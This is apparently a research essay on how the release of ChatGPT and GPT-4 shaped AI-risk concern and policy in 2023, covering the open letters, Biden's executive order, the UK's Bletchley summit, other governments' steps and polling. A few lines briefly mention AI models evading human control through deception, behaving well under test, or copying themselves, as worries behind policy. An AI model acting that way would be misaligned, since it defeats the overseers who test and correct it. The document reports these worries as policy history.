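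Self-interest may explain why some executives signed, but it does not easily explain why the academics did, since they had no product to sell, and it fits Hinton worst. It also does not explain the timing, since companies could have profited from sounding powerful in 2021 too.

Some experts disagreed about the danger. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign the May statement. Andrew Ng, who had attended the Asilomar conference in 2017, responded in June with a letter to his readers titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* Many of Hinton's students and colleagues told him that the threat was hypothetical. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days later he concluded in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements". He worried mainly about AI systems that act directly on the physical world and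 share the same weaknesses.

### Cause or opportunity?

The releases may have produced the letters, or a network of worried people may have had its arguments ready and used the attention the releases brought. Both explanations predict letters in spring 2023, so it is better to test them by looking at what the same people did at other times.

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, asked for more research in 2015. It did not call for a halt when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, although much of the literature it later cited was already available. In 2023 it asked companies to stop. Its leaders held much the same beliefs in 2015 and 2023, so their beliefs alone cannot account for the stronger demand. In their explanations, Tegmark and Bengio both point to what the new systems could do.

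The network also published no comparable letter in the almost four months after ChatGPT's release. It may have reacted mainly to the leap in capability with GPT-4, or to the series of launches by Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The open letter's complaint about an "out-of-control race" suggests that the launches mattered more.

The releases therefore probably explain the March letter's timing and central demand, while its arguments and speed came from people who had prepared for years. The evidence that GPT-4 prompted the May statement is weaker. Nobody has explained publicly why it came in May, its text refers to no system, and its most famous signatory had changed his mind because of a different model. In his testimony, Krueger called 2023 a "watershed moment" for the statement but described ChatGPT as unfortunate, saying it had made AI companies so powerful that they became harder to regulate.

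## What turned the United States government towards AI risk in 2023?

Within eleven months of ChatGPT's release, the United States government required developers to report on their most powerful future models. Some federal work on AI came before ChatGPT. On 4 October 2022, the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles for automated systems that affect people's access to things like jobs, credit and health care. Three days later, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials justified the rules by pointing to China's military modernisation and its surveillance of its own citizens.

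The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. It gives organisations a voluntary method for finding and managing the risks of their AI systems. Congress had ordered the framework two years earlier, and NIST had circulated drafts during 2022, so it was not a reaction to ChatGPT.

None of these measures required American developers to tell the government about their models. The chip rules treated powerful AI as a danger in Chinese hands, while the Blueprint was mostly about unfair treatment by systems already in use. Diamond reports in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* that several people who had advised the White House on AI considered the Blueprint an important foundation but worried that the administration was giving AI too little attention.

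### How Biden's interest grew

In spring 2023 Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, brought a laptop into the Oval Office and showed him ChatGPT. They asked it about a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Biden's home state of Delaware, a case he had recently joked about with Bruce Springsteen. The chatbot explained the case in terms for a six-year-old, wrote a legal brief and turned the ruling into a Springsteen song. Biden also saw an AI-generated picture of his dog at the presidential desk. Quartz quotes Prabhakar as saying that his first reaction was "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." In TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), she said he then immediately asked how people would use it, what other countries were doing and what the risks were.

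Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, dates the meeting to March, and Diamond dates it to early April. It followed GPT-4's release, because by then Biden had already talked to Springsteen at an award ceremony on 21 March. But the reporters who describe the meeting credit ChatGPT rather than GPT-4. Levy writes that the later executive order "all happened because ChatGPT had stunned the world".

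TIME goes further and suggests that the order might not have happened without Prabhakar. That probably overstates the effect of one afternoon, because Biden already knew about the technology and Diamond reports that his staff had considered AI a top priority for weeks. Jeff Zients, who became chief of staff in February and knew the technology industry well, was pressing for faster work. By June, senior officials were meeting two or three times a week on AI policy.

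The demonstrations influenced what Biden asked for. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, as saying that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and heard software copy a voice from three seconds of speech. The prospect of convincing fakes led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated content, and he worried that swindlers might phone older people in a relative's voice. Kingdon had listed a policy maker's personal experience among the things that can push a problem onto the agenda, and Biden's is a clear example. Biden worried mainly about fraud and deception, although Reed added that a film about a murderous rogue AI, which the two men watched at Camp David, gave the president more to worry about.

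Officials also said they believed Washington had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. This reason was unrelated to AI's capabilities. It made them readier to respond to a new technology, but it can't explain why they did so much more about AI in 2023, since they could have drawn the same lesson a year earlier.

These accounts come largely from officials who had an interest in appearing quick and attentive, but people with less reason to flatter the White House gave similar ones. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee told Diamond of a "wake-up call" inside the government. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy at the White House until 2022, said ChatGPT served to "democratize the fear" that specialists already felt, and that Congress and the White House then "went into high gear".

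### The May meeting and Altman's testimony

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. President Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". The White House readout (2023) lists risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. That morning the administration had announced $140 million for seven research institutes, a public test of several companies' models at a hacking conference, and plans for draft guidance on the government's own use of AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) presents these steps as a continuation of the Blueprint and the NIST framework.

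Neither document mentions ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the open letters, but the guest list suggests that the new models mattered. It included OpenAI and Anthropic but not Amazon or Meta, which were much larger companies. The main reason to invite OpenAI and Anthropic was the models they had built.

Senators referred more directly to ChatGPT and the March letter. On 16 May Sam Altman testified before a Senate judiciary subcommittee, whose chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing with a recording of an imitation of his own voice reading words written by ChatGPT. The senators asked Altman about the pause that the letter had called for. Altman said that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong", and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Blumenthal also cited Congress's failure to act in time on social media.

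### GPT-4 as a yardstick

On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, strengthen their cybersecurity and research ways to mark AI-generated content. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that the government had not explained how it would enforce the commitments.

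Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered the agreement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. Its text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), names GPT-4 to help define the agreement's scope, not as a reason for it. Commitments about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any already released, such as GPT-4. The March letter had set almost the same threshold, but the companies agreed only to take precautions, not to stop development.

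This definition left out GPT-4 and all weaker models, as the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out. The government changed it when eight more companies signed on 12 September. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), each new signatory had to apply the commitments to any generative model more powerful than its own current best, so a company could no longer avoid them by building models no more powerful than GPT-4.

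Biden did not mention ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the letters when he announced the July agreement. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he again cited the harms of social media. He also predicted more technological change in the next ten years than in the last fifty, and called this "an astounding revelation to me". He was reacting to the pace of technology in general, and the remark can't be traced to a single release.

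### Schumer's forums

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced a plan for AI legislation in June and held nine closed "insight forums" between September and December. Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, on 13 September. Schumer said everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. A December session covered "doomsday scenarios", an unlikely subject for a Senate leader's meeting two years earlier.

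The headings of Schumer's plan, which include security, accountability and innovation, do not refer to any particular model. Members of Congress proposed 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, according to figures cited in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025). They passed no comprehensive law and did not produce the policy that Schumer had wanted.

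### The executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies without needing approval from Congress, and a later president can cancel it. Aides told Landers and Barr (2023) that former president Barack Obama had helped with the draft (*How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*).

The order's main requirement for frontier AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication), and to report their security measures and safety test results. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the rule was aimed at later models.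 The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) dealt mostly with more familiar problems. Its introduction lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. The introduction also cites the speed of AI's progress as a reason to act, but the order does not mention ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the letters. One passage comes closer to the fears behind the letters because it defines the models of concern partly by their potential to escape human control through deception, which recalls Bostrom's warning about good behaviour in tests.

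Harris announced the AI Safety Institute two days later in London. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST to evaluate frontier models and write guidance for testing them. Harris acknowledged the fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but argued that an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. She did not say that a particular model release or open letter had prompted the institute.

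President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), which ended the reporting requirement. A further order required officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). The institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and federal agencies kept their chief AI officers.

### Did local officials change their minds?

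The best before-and-after measure of elite opinion in these months comes from surveys of county, municipal and township officials. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 of them in spring 2022 (their paper gives both April–May and May–June) and 504 in May and June 2023. Both surveys randomly sampled elected officials from places with more than 1,000 residents and asked the same main questions. They did not track the same people over time, so they can't show how many individuals changed their minds.

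| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is about three times the margin of error for a difference between two samples of this size. A change in the party mix of the samples can't explain the rise, because the second sample contained slightly more Republicans, who supported regulation less in both years. Republican support rose more than Democratic support, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

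Support hardly changed for the 15 specific policies in the survey, which ranged from stricter data privacy to a tax on robots, and none of the changes was significant. Officials had become more willing to say that government should regulate AI, but not clearly more supportive of any particular way of doing it. This resembles a problem that has reached the agenda before people agree on a solution. However, each official saw only five of the 15 policies, while all of them answered the general question about regulation, so the survey was better able to detect a change in those answers.

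Officials probably became somewhat more pessimistic about AI, although Hatz and colleagues also conclude that officials' expectations of its effects between 2025 and 2050 were stable. The estimates for 2023 were gloomier about jobs, incomes, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation, and each change would have been significant if tested alone. The researchers tested many questions at once, which makes some apparent changes likely by chance, and none remained significant after they corrected for this. Optimism about the period up to 2100 also fell, but the researchers used that question in a separate experiment too, so it is a less clean measure.

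The second survey took place after GPT-4's release and the March letter, and overlapped with Altman's testimony and the May statement on extinction. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out influences besides ChatGPT. They also warn that the findings may not apply to federal officials. Local officials probably learned about AI much as other citizens did, from the news or by trying a chatbot. Most of those surveyed thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to do so. Senior White House staff expected to make such decisions, and had intelligence briefings, specialist advisers and meetings with the companies.

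### Other reasons for the turn

The chip controls came before ChatGPT and were aimed at China, so rivalry with China fully explains them. It also explains part of the executive order, including a plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. But a government concerned only with beating China had little reason to ask its own leading developers for safety tests, or to spend so many pages on discrimination and consumer fraud.

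Company influence is easiest to see in the voluntary commitments, which the administration worked out with the companies. The commitments carried no penalties and exempted models already on sale. Companies had less to gain from compulsory reporting, although it was a lighter requirement than the licences Altman had proposed. Lobbying therefore helps to explain why the early measures were mild, but not why the White House wanted measures at all. The leading laboratories had much of their access to the president because of what they had just released.

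A more contested explanation is philanthropic funding. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was helping to pay AI policy staff in Washington. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, some of them close to the drafting of AI legislation. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias. They also feared it favoured licensing rules that would protect leading laboratories, including some with ties to the foundation. Horizon denied that it promoted particular policies through its fellows. Outside groups had also paid for congressional fellowships in other fields for decades.

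In December Politico also reported that RAND had helped draft the executive order. RAND, a research organisation, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Its role in the order matters more than the fellowships, because many of the fellows worked in Congress, which passed no major AI law. Open Philanthropy's funding plausibly affected which proposals were ready and who was available to explain them, the role Kingdon gives to policy entrepreneurs. But Open Philanthropy had supported work on AI risk for years before 2023 without securing a reporting rule, so its money explains the order's content better than the sudden demand for an order.

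Existing policy work had a similar role. *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a commentary on the July agreement by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the commitments correspond to the NIST framework. Officials could move quickly partly because their colleagues had already drafted much of what they needed.

Public pressure came mainly through organised groups. Boak and O'Brien report that labour and civil rights organisations, allies of Biden's party, pressed the White House to deal with AI's existing harms, which helps explain the order's long provisions on workers and discrimination. There is less sign of pressure from voters at large. In April 2023, when AI was already a priority in the West Wing, the Rethink Priorities survey found that most Americans still worried little about it in daily life. Officials described to Diamond a surge of interest in ChatGPT,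 and they responded to that attention without waiting for most of the public to become worried.

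## What turned the United Kingdom, and did other governments move too?

In March 2023 the British government thought it too early to write rules for systems like ChatGPT. By June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was planning a world summit on AI safety and citing experts who had compared AI's dangers to those of nuclear weapons. His government published several announcements in between, so the change can be dated more closely than Washington's.

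### The white paper of March 2023

On 29 March 2023 the UK Government presented Parliament with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper, or formal statement of policy plans. GPT-4 had been released two weeks earlier, and the Future of Life Institute's letter became public the same day as the white paper. Under the plans, existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, would apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, to uses of AI in their own fields. The government proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new law.

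The white paper says almost nothing about catastrophe. It never mentions extinction and mentions existential risk only once, in a box about a proposed central team for monitoring risks, as an example of "high impact but low probability" dangers. Its six illustrations of harm are a pornographic fake video, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, biased credit scoring, household devices that collect conversations, disinformation and cyberattacks. Ministers noted that some AI systems act without a person's ongoing control, but they worried mainly that this makes it hard to explain a decision or say who is responsible for it.

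The UK government's March 2023 white paper, "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", called specific rules for large language models "premature" because they might stifle innovation. But it also suggested that the government could monitor the computing power used to train models, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. There it cited evidence submitted to a 2022 government review by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank. Biden's executive order imposed a similar reporting rule seven months later. British ministers therefore had the proposal before they took much interest in the danger it addressed.

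The white paper is weak evidence of how ministers reacted to GPT-4. They had consulted on an earlier version between July and September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The white paper mentions ChatGPT only in footnotes and doesn't mention GPT-4. The government could hardly have rethought such a long document in the two weeks between GPT-4's release and the paper's publication, so the text probably reflects what officials thought over the winter.

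British officials had known the argument about AGI for some time. In the National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system whose goals conflict with people's. Britain also had researchers who specialised in the subject. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a response to the white paper in which one of them found the line on existential risk encouraging. But the 2021 strategy did not lead to a public body for testing advanced models.

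### How the taskforce changed its purpose

The body that later did this testing began as a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and had a different job at first. The government announced it on 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4's release, so GPT-4 can't have prompted it, although ChatGPT could have.

On 24 April Sunak gave the taskforce £100 million for computing infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* mentions ChatGPT and Google's Bard but is mostly about economic growth. It cites research suggesting that wide use of such models could triple national productivity growth. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, but her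 reason was that businesses and the public would need to trust AI before they adopted it.

A month later the government's language had changed. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. In their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The next day Sunak said people would be concerned by reports of existential risk, and assured them the government was looking at it very carefully.

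Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, before meeting Biden at the White House. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* mentions near the top a warning from experts the previous week that AI could endanger humanity.

On 18 June he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. According to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a key focus was now safety research in preparation for the summit. The £100 million had been meant chiefly to spread AI through the economy, but eight weeks later it was also funding research into AI's dangers. Ministers still spoke of their earlier aims of growth and better public services.

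### What persuaded Sunak?

The release of a new model does not explain the government's shift well. GPT-4 had been out for six weeks when ministers presented the taskforce as a route to growth, and no company released a comparable advance between then and June. If GPT-4 itself had alarmed Downing Street, the April announcement should have shown that alarm. But ministers may have needed longer to understand what the model could do, and some of the experts who warned them had reacted to GPT-4.

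The March letter had little visible effect on the government either, since the April announcement came almost four weeks after it. The May warnings, which included Hinton's resignation from Google and Altman's Senate testimony, fit the timing better. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, the think tank CLTR's reply to the white paper consultation, listed heightened concern about risks to the whole of society among the major developments since March.

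The extinction statement probably gave Sunak a public reason for something he was already considering. It can't have started the change, because his earlier meeting with the company heads had covered existential threats. Observers at the time still gave the statement the most weight. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor, wrote on the legal blog Inforrm that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as being in "a state of panic" in June, soon after the statement appeared.

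The company heads are a likely source of the idea. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the extinction statement within a week of meeting Sunak, although their joint statement with him does not record who raised the subject. They also had something to offer Britain, as OpenAI and Anthropic were opening offices in London, and by the time Hogarth was appointed, AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

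Sunak's advisers were worried too. Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research agency, had advised him on the taskforce since April. In a television interview two days before the summit announcement, Clifford said the models expected within two years could create threats that would kill many people, though not everyone. Hogarth had published a widely read essay in the *Financial Times* in April that called for slowing the race towards "God-like AI".

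Critics have blamed the turn on advisers sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. This may help explain whom Sunak listened to, but it explains the timing less well, because people with these views had been making their case in Britain for years.

Brexit also played a part. In March ministers wrote that leaving the European Union (EU) had freed them to make Britain an "AI superpower", and in June they wrote that it let them act more quickly. The Scottish technology site DIGIT noted in its report on the summit that the European Parliament would vote on the AI Act a week later. Britain was not a member of the Trade and Technology Council, where American and EU officials had discussed a voluntary code of conduct for AI on 31 May. A summit would bring Britain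 back into these conversations.

But ministers already had this ambition when they were calling rules for language models premature, so it explains why Sunak wanted to host a meeting better than it explains why the meeting was about catastrophic risk. That subject might still have appealed to a government looking for a role, because the EU was far ahead on ordinary regulation and no other government had yet specialised in extreme risks.

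The most likely explanation is that scientists and company heads persuaded Sunak during May, and that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had made their warnings easier to believe. The official announcements support the dates but reveal little about private conversations, and the people who took part in those conversations have reasons to exaggerate their influence.

### Bletchley

Sunak held the summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. As CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* explains, the government limited it to the safety of foundation models at the frontier of research, which excluded most of the uses of AI that the white paper had covered.

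Milligan and Deutsch reported in October 2023 that Sunak was pressing other governments to accept the words "catastrophic harm" (*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). In a speech on 26 October, he quoted the extinction statement and said that in the most unlikely and extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely, but told people not to lose sleep over it. He also announced an AI Safety Institute, which would take over the taskforce's work and test new models.

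The Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, described the run-up to the summit as turbulent. Critics objected to the short guest list and to what they saw as a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Kamala Harris did not confirm that she would attend until about a week beforehand.

Sunak largely got the wording he wanted. In the Bletchley Declaration, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They named misuse and loss of control as sources of such harm, and biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of particular concern. They also acknowledged bias, privacy and other present problems. The declaration does not mention extinction or impose any obligations on companies.

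On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on testing models before release. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, noted that the companies would give governments early access but that there were few details. According to the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Yoshua Bengio was to chair a report on the state of the science, with help from an international panel modelled on the one for climate change, and other countries would host further summits. The agreements were voluntary, but Sunak told reporters they would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance in favor of humanity*).

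Alarm about AI changed British research and diplomacy much more than British law. Sunak's views on legislation hardly changed. In March his ministers had feared that early laws would hold back innovation, and in October he again said that he would not rush to regulate. In its February 2024 reply to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government described the institute as the world's first government-backed organisation of its kind. Sunak left office that July without passing a law on frontier AI.

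The emphasis on safety also weakened later. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform public services* (Meyer, 2025) presented the change as a retreat from AI safety. The institute kept testing models after the change.

### Other governments in the same months

Four other authorities acted on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, between late March and mid-June 2023.

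| Authority | Step | Main worries |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | Ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data (30 March) | Privacy, inaccurate personal data, access by children |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Published draft rules for generative AI services (11 April) | Political content, false information, personal data, intellectual property |
| G7 leaders | Started the Hiroshima process on generative AI (20 May) | Copyright, disinformation, transparency |
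| European Parliament | Voted to add duties for foundation models to the AI Act (14 June) | Health and safety, fundamental rights, illegal content, copyright |

In Italy the trigger was partly a fault in ChatGPT on 20 March, which let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Italian authority also found no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model, and no check that users were over 13. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

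None of these complaints depended on how capable GPT-4 was. In February the same authority had acted against Replika, a much less capable companion chatbot, over similar risks to children. The authority probably turned to ChatGPT because so many Italians were using it.

Chinese officials were concerned with what chatbots might tell the public. The April draft required generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and prohibited content that encouraged the overthrow of the state. It also required a security assessment before a company could offer a service to the public. The final rules, which took effect on 15 August, were milder and exempted systems that the public could not use.

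These rules continued earlier work. China's regulators had issued rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. The new draft also came out as Chinese companies were launching their own chatbots, beginning with Baidu's Ernie Bot in March. The draft rules dealt with content and data, although on 28 April the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to the development of AGI and to preventing its risks.

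The EU had been working on the AI Act since 2021. On 6 December 2022, its member governments agreed a version with provisions for general-purpose systems, too soon after ChatGPT's release for it to have inspired those provisions. In June 2023, the Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a version that went further. Developers of foundation models would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative systems would also have to label their output as AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. ChatGPT probably made these duties stricter and more urgent, but most of them address the same kinds of harm as the original proposal.

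On 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published a reply to the March letter. They shared some of its concerns but rejected its more "alarmist" statements, and they asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a world summit on AI. Sunak took up the idea seven weeks later, when he announced such a summit.

### One cause, several worries

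These steps all came within less than three months, which suggests a common cause, most likely ChatGPT's popularity. Data protection officials, censors and legislators all had to deal with the same very widely used product at once, and they responded according to the powers and priorities they already had. None of their first measures was mainly about catastrophe. Britain was unusual in organising its response around catastrophic risk, though by the summer the White House was also asking companies to test for extreme dangers.

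Concern about catastrophe spread to some other governments later in the year. In May the G7 leaders had listed copyright and disinformation among their topics. The voluntary code of conduct they issued on 30 October asked developers to check whether their models could help with biological or nuclear weapons, had offensive cyber abilities or could copy themselves. In September von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. The AI Act that negotiators agreed on in December put extra duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

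No advance as visible as GPT-4 came between May and December to explain this. Officials were meeting repeatedly and borrowing each other's language. One recital in the AI Act mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration.

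## Which leaps in capability failed to raise concern, and why?

Concern and policy both shifted in the months after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, so those two releases are the obvious ones to study but a poor test of whether leaps in capability raise concern. If developers made ten comparable leaps and concern jumped after only one, anyone who studied only that one would find a jump in every case they examined, although the true rate was one in ten. To avoid this selection bias, researchers have to choose cases by the size of the leap and only then measure how opinion changed.

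The comparison includes nine other advances between 2019 and 2025. No survey shows a jump in concern like the one in 2023 after any of them. But pollsters rarely repeated questions about AI before 2021, so surveys could have missed a small or brief reaction to the earlier models.

### Before ChatGPT

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it warned of misuse and released only the smallest of four versions. That version had 124 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), while the largest had about 1.5 billion. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) lists the feared misuses, including fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The company hoped that delaying the largest version would also give the public time to adapt to a world where it is "prudent to mistrust everything they read a little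 more".

Few members of the public noticed GPT-2, but researchers argued over whether OpenAI should publish it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites a blog post from three days after the announcement, titled "OpenAI trains language model, mass hysteria ensues". According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), both sides borrowed arguments from computer security, where people who find a flaw tell the software's maker before the public. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) expresses doubt that OpenAI could detect misuse that people planned in private. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes critics' complaint that outsiders could not properly evaluate a model they did not have. By the time OpenAI released the full version in November 2019, anyone could try GPT-2 on a website called Talk to Transformer, but Twitter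 users still mentioned it only about 20 times a day.

GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI kept it behind a waiting list until late 2021, and again the people who worried in public were mostly specialists, some of whom wrote about its use for extremist propaganda. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments do. Biologists had worked on this problem for fifty years. The coverage was admiring, and two of AlphaFold 2's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Laypeople had to take biologists' word for the achievement, and it didn't obviously threaten anyone.

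In YouGov's British polls, which span all three systems, the share naming AI as a likely cause of extinction barely grew between 2016 and January 2022, though support for government contingency plans rose considerably. Some people were already worried about AI in general. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), Kelley, Moessner and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries. Most expected AI to affect society significantly, and worry was one of the four main themes in respondents' feelings about it.

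Image generators are the hardest of the early cases to explain. OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Stability AI made Stable Diffusion free to download that August. Anyone could judge the pictures, and illustrators protested loudly. In September, Representative Anna Eshoo of California urged the White House to act on Stable Diffusion because people were using it to make violent and pornographic images. Yet the Pew Research Center's measure of concern barely moved between November 2021 and December 2022. Swiss acceptance of AI did fall over a longer period, with significant drops for four of the seven uses that Baumann and colleagues asked about. But their second survey also came after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to image generators.

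Public discussion of AI was still fairly technical in 2022. Miyazaki and colleagues found that "data", "technology" and "datascience" were among the words that most distinguished AI tweets before ChatGPT from those after it.

### GPT-4o and the poll that seemed to show alarm

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, and gave free users limited access to it. Within days, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's long-term safety team, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

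The AI Policy Institute questioned 1,089 registered voters on 18 May for its *Poll*, which had a margin of error of 5.2 points. The institute showed them videos of the demonstrations and told them about the departures. It reported that nearly six in ten felt more worried about AI's growth because of GPT-4o, while 24% felt excited, and that 77% wanted the government to require safety tests of powerful models.

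These figures do not show that GPT-4o made anyone more worried. The institute had no earlier measurement to compare them with, and its announcement describes the same 57% in one place as people who became more worried and in another as people who are worried. Respondents may have treated those as the same thing. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) found that people who are asked how an event changed their attitude often report the attitude itself. A voter who had worried about AI for years and was unmoved by the videos could still pick "worried" because it was closest to her opinion.

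The institute's other results support the same conclusion. Only 40% of voters found the demonstrations more impressive than they had expected, and 38% found them less impressive. Since 57% said they were worried, at least 17% must have said so without finding the demonstrations more impressive than expected. The 57% is only five points above the 52% whom Pew had found more concerned than excited the previous summer, although the two questions differ.

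Pollsters have used such questions since at least 1954, when a survey cited by Graham and Coppock asked whether Senator Joseph McCarthy's support would make people more or less likely to vote for a politician. Graham and Coppock recommend instead asking people for their current attitude and what it would have been had they never heard of the event, then taking the difference. In their test, the usual question got the direction of an effect wrong far more often than this alternative did, and *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* repeats that result while correcting several details. The AI Policy Institute also had a reason to prefer a large number, since it exists to show that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation.

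Asking the same question repeatedly detects change better, as the statistician Lumley (2022) points out, and neither Pew's measure of concern nor YouGov's measure of worry about extinction was higher in the second half of 2024 than a year earlier. However, the think tank ITIF (2024) reports that a May 2024 survey of over 2,000 American adults found more worry, anxiety and fear about AI than a similar survey the year before, though curiosity was still the most common feeling. That rise may be real, but GPT-4o could have influenced opinion for at most a couple of weeks of that year.

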